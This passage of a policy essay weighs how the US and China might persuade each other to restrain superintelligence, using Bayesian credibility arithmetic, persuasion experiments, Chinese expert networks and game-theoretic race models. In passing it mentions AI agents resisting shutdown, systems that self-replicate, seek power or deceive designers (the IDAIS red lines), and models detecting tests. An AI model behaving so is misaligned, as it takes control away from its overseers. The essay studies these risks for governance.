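The warning has barely changed Beijing's estimate. Suppose Washington can also bind itself, for instance by halting its companies' largest training runs and letting Chinese inspectors verify the halt. Beijing thinks Washington would both warn and bind itself with probability 0.60 if the danger were real, but only 0.05 if it were bluffing. The same formula gives a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.215, or about 0.84, that the danger is real.

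| What Beijing observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Beijing's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning, with no chance for Washington to bind itself | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| A warning, and Washington binds itself | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| A warning, and Washington chooses not to bind itself | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| No warning | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The third row is the worst case for anyone who hopes to persuade by argument alone. If Beijing thinks Washington could have bound itself and chose not to, Washington's warning makes the danger seem less likely than before, because a frightened government would probably have done more than talk. The same calculation applies when Americans hear a warning from China.

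These results depend heavily on the assumption that a bluffing rival would almost always issue a warning. If Beijing put that probability at 0.45 rather than 0.90, a bare warning would raise its belief from 0.30 to nearly one half. There is reason to think governments don't warn so freely. A president who told Beijing that AI might kill everyone would soon have to explain to his own voters why American companies were still building it. In September 2026 Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering", the Los Angeles Times reports. Those would be odd statements from governments trying to frighten each other into slowing down. The sceptics' model better fits the Biden administration, which warned about AI while restricting chips.

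The calculation also assumes that a listener has to accept or reject a warning on the speaker's word. But a self-interest appeal is usually an argument, which a listener can check without trusting the speaker. If Chinese scientists can test whether an AI agent resists being switched off, an American warning only has to prompt them to run the test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face "very closely". Nobody in Washington staged that incident to slow China down, so Chinese officials can learn from it without trusting Washington. This reply is much weaker for superintelligence itself, because nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet.

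### Experiments on distrust and framing

People may distrust a rival's proposal more than the arithmetic justifies. Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that tested for it. In the first, Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli peace plan less when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

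The second study also found that reactions depended on political outlook. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. If officials react the same way, an American proposal might fail with a Chinese general but get a fair hearing from a scientist who already favours cooperation. The third study looked at whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote it. AI proposals can easily be read in different ways. An American who offers "safety testing of advanced models" may mean a laboratory exercise, while a Chinese reader imagines foreign inspectors going through a company's secrets.

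Some devaluation is reasonable, since an enemy's enthusiasm for a plan suggests that it contains something you have missed, but devaluation out of anger is harder to justify. *Concessions for Concessions Sake* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of Jewish Israelis. Their approval of a peace settlement with fixed terms depended strongly on whether the researchers presented it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or for the Palestinians. The researchers also found that rhetoric which provokes indignation makes people want to punish a rival even when they gain nothing material by it. An appeal to shared interest is unlikely to persuade people in that mood, because they would count the rival's benefit against the deal.

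Another study bears on whether persuaders can succeed by choosing a different fear or benefit to talk about. In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested campaigners' suggestion that people would support emissions cuts more readily if they heard about green jobs, better health or stronger communities instead of climate risk. They ran two survey experiments, which covered 1,675 US citizens in the published version, according to Climate Home News. None of the alternatives did significantly better than the argument about climate risk, and the researchers advised policymakers to keep using it.

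This is a reason not to expect too much from careful wording, but the experiments aren't closely comparable to AI diplomacy. By 2016 most Americans had heard about climate change for years and many had made up their minds, whereas many officials are still forming a view of advanced AI. The experiments also measured average support across a population. An appeal that persuaded only a finance minister would not show up in that average, but it could change a country's policy.

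A third line of research suggests that persuaders overrate self-interest. Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, found that people overestimated how much a payment would affect their peers' willingness to give blood, and how closely others' opinions followed the interests of their groups. Experimental History's *startling differences between humans* uses the term "jukebox theory" for the general belief that you get people to do what you want by inserting coins. The essay casts doubt on the theory because those who hold it seem to apply it only to other people.

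That finding can be used against both Tegmark and the sceptics. If people exaggerate how far self-interest governs others, a persuader who talks only about the Party's survival may be neglecting better arguments. But a Chinese official who assumes that every American warning serves American interests may be making the same mistake. In the calculation, he would be putting the probability of a false warning at 0.90 when it is really much lower.

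All these studies asked ordinary people for opinions that had no consequences for them. A head of government has intelligence agencies and technical advisers who can check a rival's claim, and often has years of dealings with the people making it. This could make leaders less prone to reactive devaluation than the public. On the other hand, a leader who falls for a trick may lose office or a war, and leaders rise through institutions that reward suspicion of foreigners. The studies don't show which effect is stronger. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, came somewhat closer to decision-makers by putting scenarios about a hypothetical rising power to foreign policy staff at American think tanks as well as to the public. But think-tank staff only advise, and nobody has run such an experiment on the Politburo. The public studies are most informative about democracies,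 where a president needs voters or senators to accept a deal with a rival.

### Whether costly signals can restore trust

One common answer to the sceptics is that a government can make its warning believable by making a sacrifice. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines two kinds of outcome that game theorists distinguish. In a pooling equilibrium, every type of sender gives the same signal, so the listener can't tell a frightened government from a bluffing one. In a separating equilibrium, different types give different signals. A warning that requires no sacrifice tends to produce pooling, while a large enough sacrifice produces separation, because only a government that really fears AI would make it.

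*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies this idea to AI and describes four kinds of cost. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can incur a sunk cost, which comes at the start and can't be recovered. It can accept ongoing instalment costs, such as regular inspections. Or it can incur a reducible cost, which is high at first but may be recovered later, such as money spent on making AI systems easier to understand. A government that wanted to convince a rival about superintelligence could combine these, for instance by passing a law that limits its own companies and then admitting inspectors.

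There are at least two difficulties. First, the rival has to be able to see what the other side is giving up. Missiles and warheads have signatures that the other side can detect, but counting algorithms or working out what each of them can do is much harder, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes. A halt that Beijing can't observe gives it no more evidence than a promise would. Second, if the winner of the race would dominate the world, a dishonest government might sacrifice a great deal to trick its rival into stopping. If a bluffing Washington would bind itself with probability 0.30 instead of 0.05, Beijing's belief that Washington is sincere would rise only to about 0.46, even after it saw the inspections.

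Washington has already sent Beijing a costly signal, though not about safety. Export controls cost American chip makers sales in China, and the government accepted that loss to keep a lead. A Chinese official who compares those controls with a warning about superintelligence that required no sacrifice has good reason to think the controls show what Washington really wants.

Some warnings do go against the interests of the people who give them. By September 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies were saying that their own systems might be unsafe and that the industry should slow down, even though saying so could hurt their sales. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the Geneva talks, discusses Beijing's possible reactions in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He says that if Chinese leaders take safety seriously,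 they will see a "blinking warning" for their own companies, which are only a few months behind. But he says they may also see a chance to sell Chinese models around the world while Americans argue among themselves. So a warning that goes against the speaker's interests can convince a rival that the speaker is sincere without persuading the rival to hold back.

Something similar happened in the other direction that month, when China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. That is plausible, because a warning to the Party that AI might escape its control also gives Chinese companies a reason for caution. But the article appeared about a week before Xi's visit to Washington, so its author may have had American readers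 in mind. Top American officials still doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. They could believe the Chinese were sincerely worried about AI and still expect them to cheat.

### Pressure with narrow talks

McGuire concludes that better arguments will not persuade Beijing and that Washington should instead change the circumstances China faces. He considers three ways to do so. The United States could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the superpowers. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every gap in the controls so that China falls further behind. He calls the third option the only responsible choice.

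He estimates that China is eight months behind and that much tighter controls could stretch this to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat and would want an agreement that limited it, even modestly. He argues that they would also comply with the agreement, because they would fear that superior American AI would catch them cheating. The plan is therefore an inducement, and it doesn't depend on Chinese officials becoming more afraid of losing control.

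A two-year American lead would give China more reason to want limits, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win. McGuire's plan therefore relies on Washington building a decisive advantage and then agreeing to limit it, which Chinese strategists believe great powers never do. Tighter controls would also strengthen Beijing's best evidence that the appeal is a trap.

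The Wire China reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the same Council, argues that the chip controls have failed and that the two governments should negotiate a safety agreement. China Books Review's *Before parity* takes a position between pressure and negotiation, recommending "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" on the assumption that China will eventually catch up and that Washington has only a short time to shape the rules.

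Informed observers disagree about what Beijing does from a position of weakness. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind, which supports McGuire's view. Remler doubts that Beijing would seek a negotiated solution if it saw its position as weak. Center thinks the politics have changed because China now has several capable models, which give its leaders confidence. Chinese interest did grow during 2026, but over the same months American models became more alarming and some caused serious incidents. The timing alone therefore can't show whether the growing American lead was responsible.

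The sceptics are closer to agreement on talks. McGuire wants any dialogue to cover only safety and exclude export controls. Center would look for small areas of shared interest, with a way to test whether China keeps its word. RAND suggests starting with nontechnical subjects such as how to report AI incidents. All three of China's existing AI regulations require some form of reporting, and Americans might learn something from them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. That is more ambitious because, as RAND points out, a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone train a model to have it.

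Crawford and Sobel's model helps explain why narrow subjects are a sensible place to start. McGuire himself says both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. The two governments want nearly the same thing on that subject, so each has little to gain by exaggerating and can believe more of what the other says. Restraint on superintelligence is the hardest subject by the same standard, because each side would like the other to hold back a little more than it does itself. An agreement about terrorists might give officials practice dealing with each other, but it would not remove either side's motive to exaggerate the danger of superintelligence.

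## The view that a government is persuaded by its own experts

A third view of how governments come to take AI risk seriously is that officials accept the danger as their own problem when scientists and advisers they already trust explain it to them, and that a foreign argument matters only if such people take it up. This view starts from the fact that a Chinese computer scientist who tells Beijing that AI could escape human control is more believable than an American diplomat with the same warning, because the scientist has little to gain from a weaker China. On this view, what Musk told ministers in May 2023 mattered less than what Chinese specialists were telling each other at Tsinghua University that same week.

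This view is compatible with parts of the other two. The argument that reaches a leader may still be about the survival of the Party, so Tegmark could be right about which argument persuades rulers even if he is wrong about who can make it. The sceptics could also be right that Beijing discounts American warnings, but this would matter less if Chinese scientists were giving the same warnings.

A warning could persuade Beijing more if it came from a Chinese scientist than from an American. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, Beijing started with a 0.30 chance that the danger is real, and an American warning raised its estimate only to 0.31. Suppose Beijing thinks a Chinese scientist would raise the alarm with probability 0.80 if the danger were real and 0.30 if it weren't. His warning would raise the estimate to 0.24 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.53. But if officials suspect that he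 says such things to please foreign colleagues, they might put the probability of a false alarm at 0.70, and his warning would raise the estimate only to 0.33. So the view depends on experts being able to learn from foreigners without seeming to speak for them.

### From the laboratory to the Politburo

In China the route runs roughly from technical researchers to policy advisers to Party bodies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) follows it from about 2020. One of Sheehan's first examples is a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University. Gao and his co-authors argued that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Researchers abroad had debated similar claims for years, as Sheehan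 notes, but Gao was a new and better-connected advocate.

The second stage came in September of that year, when an expert committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, issued ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. China's first binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes, which followed soon afterwards, dealt with online content instead. But in October 2023, about two years after the committee issued its norms, Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that used nearly the same phrase about human control.

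That is probably the clearest evidence of this route, but it has limits. Senior Party leaders had been asking for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national control over the technology. Moving from that to "human control" was a small change. The phrase also entered the ministry's norms two years before the main international dialogues on AI safety began, so it is better evidence that Chinese advisers influence Chinese texts than that foreigners influence those advisers.

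Sheehan explains that scholars matter so much in this system because academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and because Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American technology executives to shape public debate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) adds evidence from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese-language documents. Together, the two studies identify most of the influential people.

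| Person | Position | Argument | Access to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Computer scientist, Peking University | Self-improving AGI would be catastrophic without countermeasures | Led a Politburo study session on AI; sits on state advisory bodies |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing | Received a public letter of praise from Xi |
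| Xue Lan | Technology policy scholar, Tsinghua | Governments should fund and share AI safety research as a public good | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua | Great powers should cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry | Long career in the foreign ministry |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Advanced AI could cause human extinction | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |
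| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research should shift urgently towards safety | Runs a state-affiliated laboratory |

The last column shows who could speak to officials but not what they said. Gao briefed the Politburo in 2018, three years before his paper on AGI. Zheng Nanning, another computer scientist, briefed it in April 2025 and three months later warned in public that AI might escape control by improving itself, according to the *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but outsiders see only official summaries of those sessions.

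The experts also disagree about urgency. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou wanted to rebalance research towards safety immediately. A leader who preferred to wait could therefore also cite an eminent scientist.

### How the experts got an institution

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the most visible thing these experts have built. In November 2023 Britain invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce government institutes for testing such systems. Following this example, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues report that at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to remarks by Tegmark with enthusiasm for the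 idea. This case of a foreigner's argument gaining Chinese advocates is much better documented than Musk's visit, although Tegmark was talking to people who were already interested.

The next month the Party's leadership called for an AI safety oversight system, which some took as a sign of support. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In February 2025 CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among the rival groups.

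AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), by the same three researchers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, confirmed Fu Ying's statement that the association had government support. But the researchers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA doesn't test AI models itself, though some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad, and it was still doing so in July 2026, when it held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure.

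Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but they also think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. Both could be true if the experts offered officials a place that came with a mandate to discuss extinction. In that case, the experts succeeded by attaching their cause to an interest their government already had, without first having to convince it that AI might escape control.

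### What scientists' dialogues can carry across borders

In a Track 2 dialogue, scientists, former officials or scholars from rival states talk without speaking for their governments. Such meetings could carry an argument across a border in several steps. A foreign scientist presents evidence to a colleague who can check it. The colleague repeats the experiment at home, puts the result in terms that suit domestic politics, and takes it to an advisory committee or ministry. By the time a minister hears the argument, it comes from a compatriot with Chinese data. (Supporters often cite the Soviet and American scientists who met during the Cold War.)

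At least one expert dialogue seems to have prepared the way for official talks. The Brookings Institution and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua have convened experts on AI in national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits those talks with helping to lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. That meeting was an achievement, though the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls.

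The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deal more directly with loss of control. Yao founded them in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers or regulators about any of this.

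The signatories in Beijing included the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary, according to Sheehan. The dialogue may have helped, but a company that sent its chief executive to such a meeting was probably inclined to sign anyway.

In later statements, the scientists asked more of governments. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, and that countries might make market access depend on compliance with global standards, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, Yicai Global reports.

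The scientists put misuse first at their fifth and latest meeting, held in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that people with minimal technical skill would within a year gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and lists loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. The following month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described planned talks with China as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China. That is close to the scientists' concern, but after the alarm over Mythos neither government needed scientists to suggest the subject.

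*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more contributors and was less demanding of governments. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, a year after the first, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zhou sat on the steering committee alongside Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The contributors agreed on which research problems matter most, including how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested, and how to define red lines for AI that undermines human control.

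The Consensus also appeals to self-interest. It says that it is in the interest of the leading AI powers to agree on sharing information and research, and that doing so often carries "little to no competitive cost". It exempts sensitive intellectual property, but the exemption might have to be quite wide, because tests of a model's hacking ability are both on the Consensus's list of priorities and among RAND's examples of safety work that could help a rival.

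### Whether the scientists' words reached official texts

The Chinese participants seem to have contributed arguments as well as absorbing Western ones. In July 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of advisers published a report, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the scientists at Venice used the same idea as the title of their statement.

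The phrase "red lines" has a clearer path into Chinese institutions. CnAISDA's founding document calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its wording resembles that of IDAIS, but people from the same circle were involved in both. This shows that they could put these words into a document with government support, but not that they persuaded a ministry to adopt them.

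Other matches are weaker. MIRI records that in July 2026 Xi called for measures against loss of control and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The phrase "early warning" need not have come from CnAISDA, because the Party's National Security Commission had approved guidelines for an early-warning system in May 2023, before IDAIS existed, and the phrase is common in Chinese documents about disasters and disease.

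The phrase "loss of control" is more distinctive. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known mention of that risk in relation to AI specifically. She still doubts that the mention shows concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match what people want. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. The Party may therefore have taken the term from experts but given it much of its meaning itself.

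### Whether example persuades

A related claim is that governments learn more from what other countries do at home than from what their diplomats recommend. A state that regulates its own developers makes a sacrifice, which makes its warnings more credible abroad. Its policies also give foreign experts an example to show their own ministers. A Chinese adviser who wants a safety institute can point to the British one and say that China will have no say if it doesn't build its own.

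China has certainly copied AI safety measures from abroad. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published safety commitments that closely mirror the Seoul pledges, signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since used software written by the British institute to test Chinese and foreign models for dangerous capabilities.

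The Chinese founders copied selectively, which suggests they used judgment. By the time CnAISDA appeared, France and India had announced institutes made up of existing organisations, and neither had mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders adopted the same structure but kept the earlier British focus on catastrophic risk. If they had only wanted to match the latest foreign model, they could have dropped that focus.

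But the pledges China copied are voluntary, and a company can adopt the text of one without doing the safety work. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of the domestic pledges in July 2025.

The dates also fit poorly with the claim that American self-regulation in particular persuades Beijing. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025. Weeks later, at the Paris summit where CnAISDA debuted, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Chinese statements about AI risk still became more explicit over the next year and a half. The British example may have been enough, or Beijing may have seen a chance to lead where Washington had withdrawn.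 Either way, Chinese officials did not need American restraint to say more about the danger.

Washington did not copy China's binding rules on generative AI, but the rules did help some Americans argue for talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite them as a reason to think that Beijing might be ready for a serious discussion. Setting an example may therefore make a government look like a better partner without leading its rival to imitate it. No government has yet tried the strongest example, which would be to halt its own companies' most dangerous work and see whether a rival follows.

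### Reasons to doubt the experts' influence

Chinese experts may tell foreign colleagues what they want to hear. CnAISDA's English name lists safety before development, while its Chinese name lists development first. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. Experts who warn of extinction get invited to Oxford and Venice, and their government gets a seat in discussions it fears being left out of, so both have a reason to express concern about extinction even if they don't believe it is a risk.

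This objection is stronger against the association than against its leading members. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". AI Frontiers describes that conference as almost exclusively domestic until 2025, so most of his audience was Chinese. Chinese university researchers have also published a good deal of technical work on keeping AI under control, which is more effort than politeness would require. The Chinese text of CnAISDA's founding document also keeps the reference to existential risk, although the document was presented in Paris.

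A sincere expert may still have little influence. Many observers expected the Party's 2024 call for oversight to produce a body that tests advanced models, but a platform for meeting foreigners appeared first. A later Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions the risks of the most advanced systems only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Experts and officials also differ outside China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes UN consultations with more than 1,500 written submissions, in which most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group whose top priority was helping countries build up their AI capacity.

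The United States is a harder case for this view than China. By September 2026 some of the country's best-informed experts were openly alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, ETV Bharat reports. The president still called the concern a hoax, even though these experts worked for American companies. Supporters of the view can reply that he trusted other experts, which may be true. But if a "trusted" expert just means one whom the government heeded, no evidence could count against the view. Washington does seem to have responded to a demonstration of what an American system could already do, and this may have influenced it more than the scientists' predictions did. MacCarthy and Schonander report that after Mythos the administration considered requiring a government review before companies release new models.

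Limits on public dissent in China create a different problem. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese experts can advise the state within boundaries it sets but cannot put independent pressure on it. Her example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later warned that a national cyber-identification system would expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her social media account. A scientist who warns that AI might escape control is safer, because the warning gives the state a reason to supervise AI more closely.

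The experts whom foreigners hear from are therefore a selected group, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a country where they could speak freely. Dialogue with them can bring foreign arguments about AI safety into China, but it can also spread official Chinese positions abroad, including those on chips. Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report takes loss of control seriously, but it also criticises export controls and ends with a chapter on building "a community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi's signature slogans.

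### Telling influence from use

If experts influence officials, their advice should sometimes lead to policies that officials would not otherwise have chosen. If officials merely use experts, the experts will be prominent only when their message suits existing policy. Most of the evidence so far fits both accounts, because speeches, dialogues and a new association require little sacrifice from the Party and improve its standing abroad.

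Better evidence would start with a specific proposal, since "safe and controllable" is too vague to trace. For example, Yao or Zhou might recommend a test for whether an AI agent resists being shut down, and a ministry that had shown no interest might later require that test. The evidence would be stronger if the requirement first appeared in a Chinese document meant for companies or local officials, since Beijing would gain little abroad from it. Records of what advisers told the Politburo would be better still, but outsiders are unlikely to see them soon.

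If the government gave CnAISDA or one of its members its own budget and the power to demand access to companies' unreleased models, that would also be evidence of persuasion, because officials would be sacrificing something for the experts' cause. If an expert asked for something unwelcome, such as a pause in the development of Chinese models while American ones continued to advance, and kept his place on an advisory committee, that would show the government was at least willing to hear advice it disliked.

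New testing rules may provide the first real case of experts changing policy. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to require more testing of models before their release. Beijing could test mainly for forbidden political content, as it has before, without any influence from Yao or his colleagues. If it also tested for the behaviour covered by the red lines, and a Chinese company had to delay a profitable model that failed, there would be much stronger evidence that the experts had changed policy.

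## Whether fear of losing control makes restraint pay

Even if an appeal to self-interest convinces a government that a superintelligence could escape control and ruin everyone, including the government itself, that government still has to decide whether to keep building one. Its decision will depend on how bad it thinks the ruin would be, how much it would gain by building one first, and what it expects its rival to do. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, to work out which beliefs would make holding back worthwhile, but not to predict what governments will do.

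People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the comparison, finds this reasoning in Aschenbrenner's writing. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that knew its rival had stopped would race anyway and win. In a trust game, each side prefers mutual restraint and will hold back if it expects the other to, so mutual trust would be enough to prevent a race.

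### Two states and one choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that enough fear of losing control turns the race into a trust game, and that still more fear makes pausing worthwhile whatever the rival does. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the levels of fear at which these changes occur follow from the paper's assumptions, and anyone can check the algebra in the appendix.

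In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and one of them then wins. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the system escapes control, both states get −C. C can be greater than 1, because losing control may do more harm than a safe victory does good. Who wins also depends on the capability gap, which is one state's head start, and on σ, a measure of uncertainty that determines how easily the state behind can still win.

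A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts no such risk. The researchers take the 15 percent from surveys of AI experts, in which median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5 percent, but 38 to 51 percent of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. Respondents were asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause, and their answers give no reason to think that a pause would remove the danger completely. The 15 percent is therefore better treated as an assumption than as a measurement.

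The paper describes a "pause" as a temporary halt, but in its formulas a state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, one of them wins. Pausing in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to the treaty Tegmark has in mind.

### A simpler version with equal states

A simpler example, not from the paper, shows how the argument works. The payoffs and the 15 percent risk stay the same, but the states are equal, so each is as likely as the other to win if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins unless catastrophe occurs. W is 1, so defeat is worth nothing.

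If both states pause, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause and races wins with probability 0.85 and causes ruin with probability 0.15, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if C exceeds 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.33. To prefer pausing, then, a government has to think that the step from defeat to ruin is more than 2.33 times as bad as the step from victory to defeat. If W is only 0.7, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.33.

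The general rule in this example is that pausing beats racing against a pausing rival when

C > W ÷ (2 × risk) − 1

The threshold falls sharply as a government's estimate of the risk rises. If W is 1, a government that puts the risk at 5 percent would pause only if C were above 9, while one that puts it at 20 percent would pause if C were above 1.5. At 50 percent, a government would pause even if it thought ruin was only slightly worse than defeat.

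All this assumes that the rival is pausing. If the rival races, the result depends on whether a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose it doesn't, because the danger comes only from whichever system arrives first. The government then faces a 15 percent chance of ruin whether it races or pauses. In the other 85 percent of cases, racing gives it an even chance of victory and pausing gives it none, so racing is the better choice however large C is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe term is identical in every player's payoff and cancels out, so the players race as if the danger did not exist.

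Suppose instead that each racing project has its own independent 15 percent chance of causing ruin. If two projects race, the chance of avoiding ruin is about 72 percent (0.85 × 0.85). If the rival races, racing is worth 0.36125 − 0.2775C and pausing is worth −0.15C, so pausing is the better choice once C exceeds about 2.83.

| What happens (W = 1) | Value to the government if C = 1 | Value if C = 5 |
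|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Both race, with one shared 15 percent risk | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| Both race, with separate 15 percent risks | 0.08 | −1.03 |

When C is 1, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5 and the risk is shared, they are in a trust game, because each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When C is 5 and the risks are separate, each should pause whatever the other does.

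Tegmark's argument requires each country's program to add its own risk, which would give a frightened Chinese government reason to stop even if American companies carried on. That assumption seems right if several powerful systems would appear at about the same time, or if a close pursuer makes the leader cut more corners. It seems wrong if the first superintelligence would quickly determine the outcome, good or bad, before a second existed. People who expect the winner to gain an overwhelming advantage tend to believe the first system would be decisive in this way, so the governments most tempted to race are also the least likely to think their own restraint would make anyone safer.

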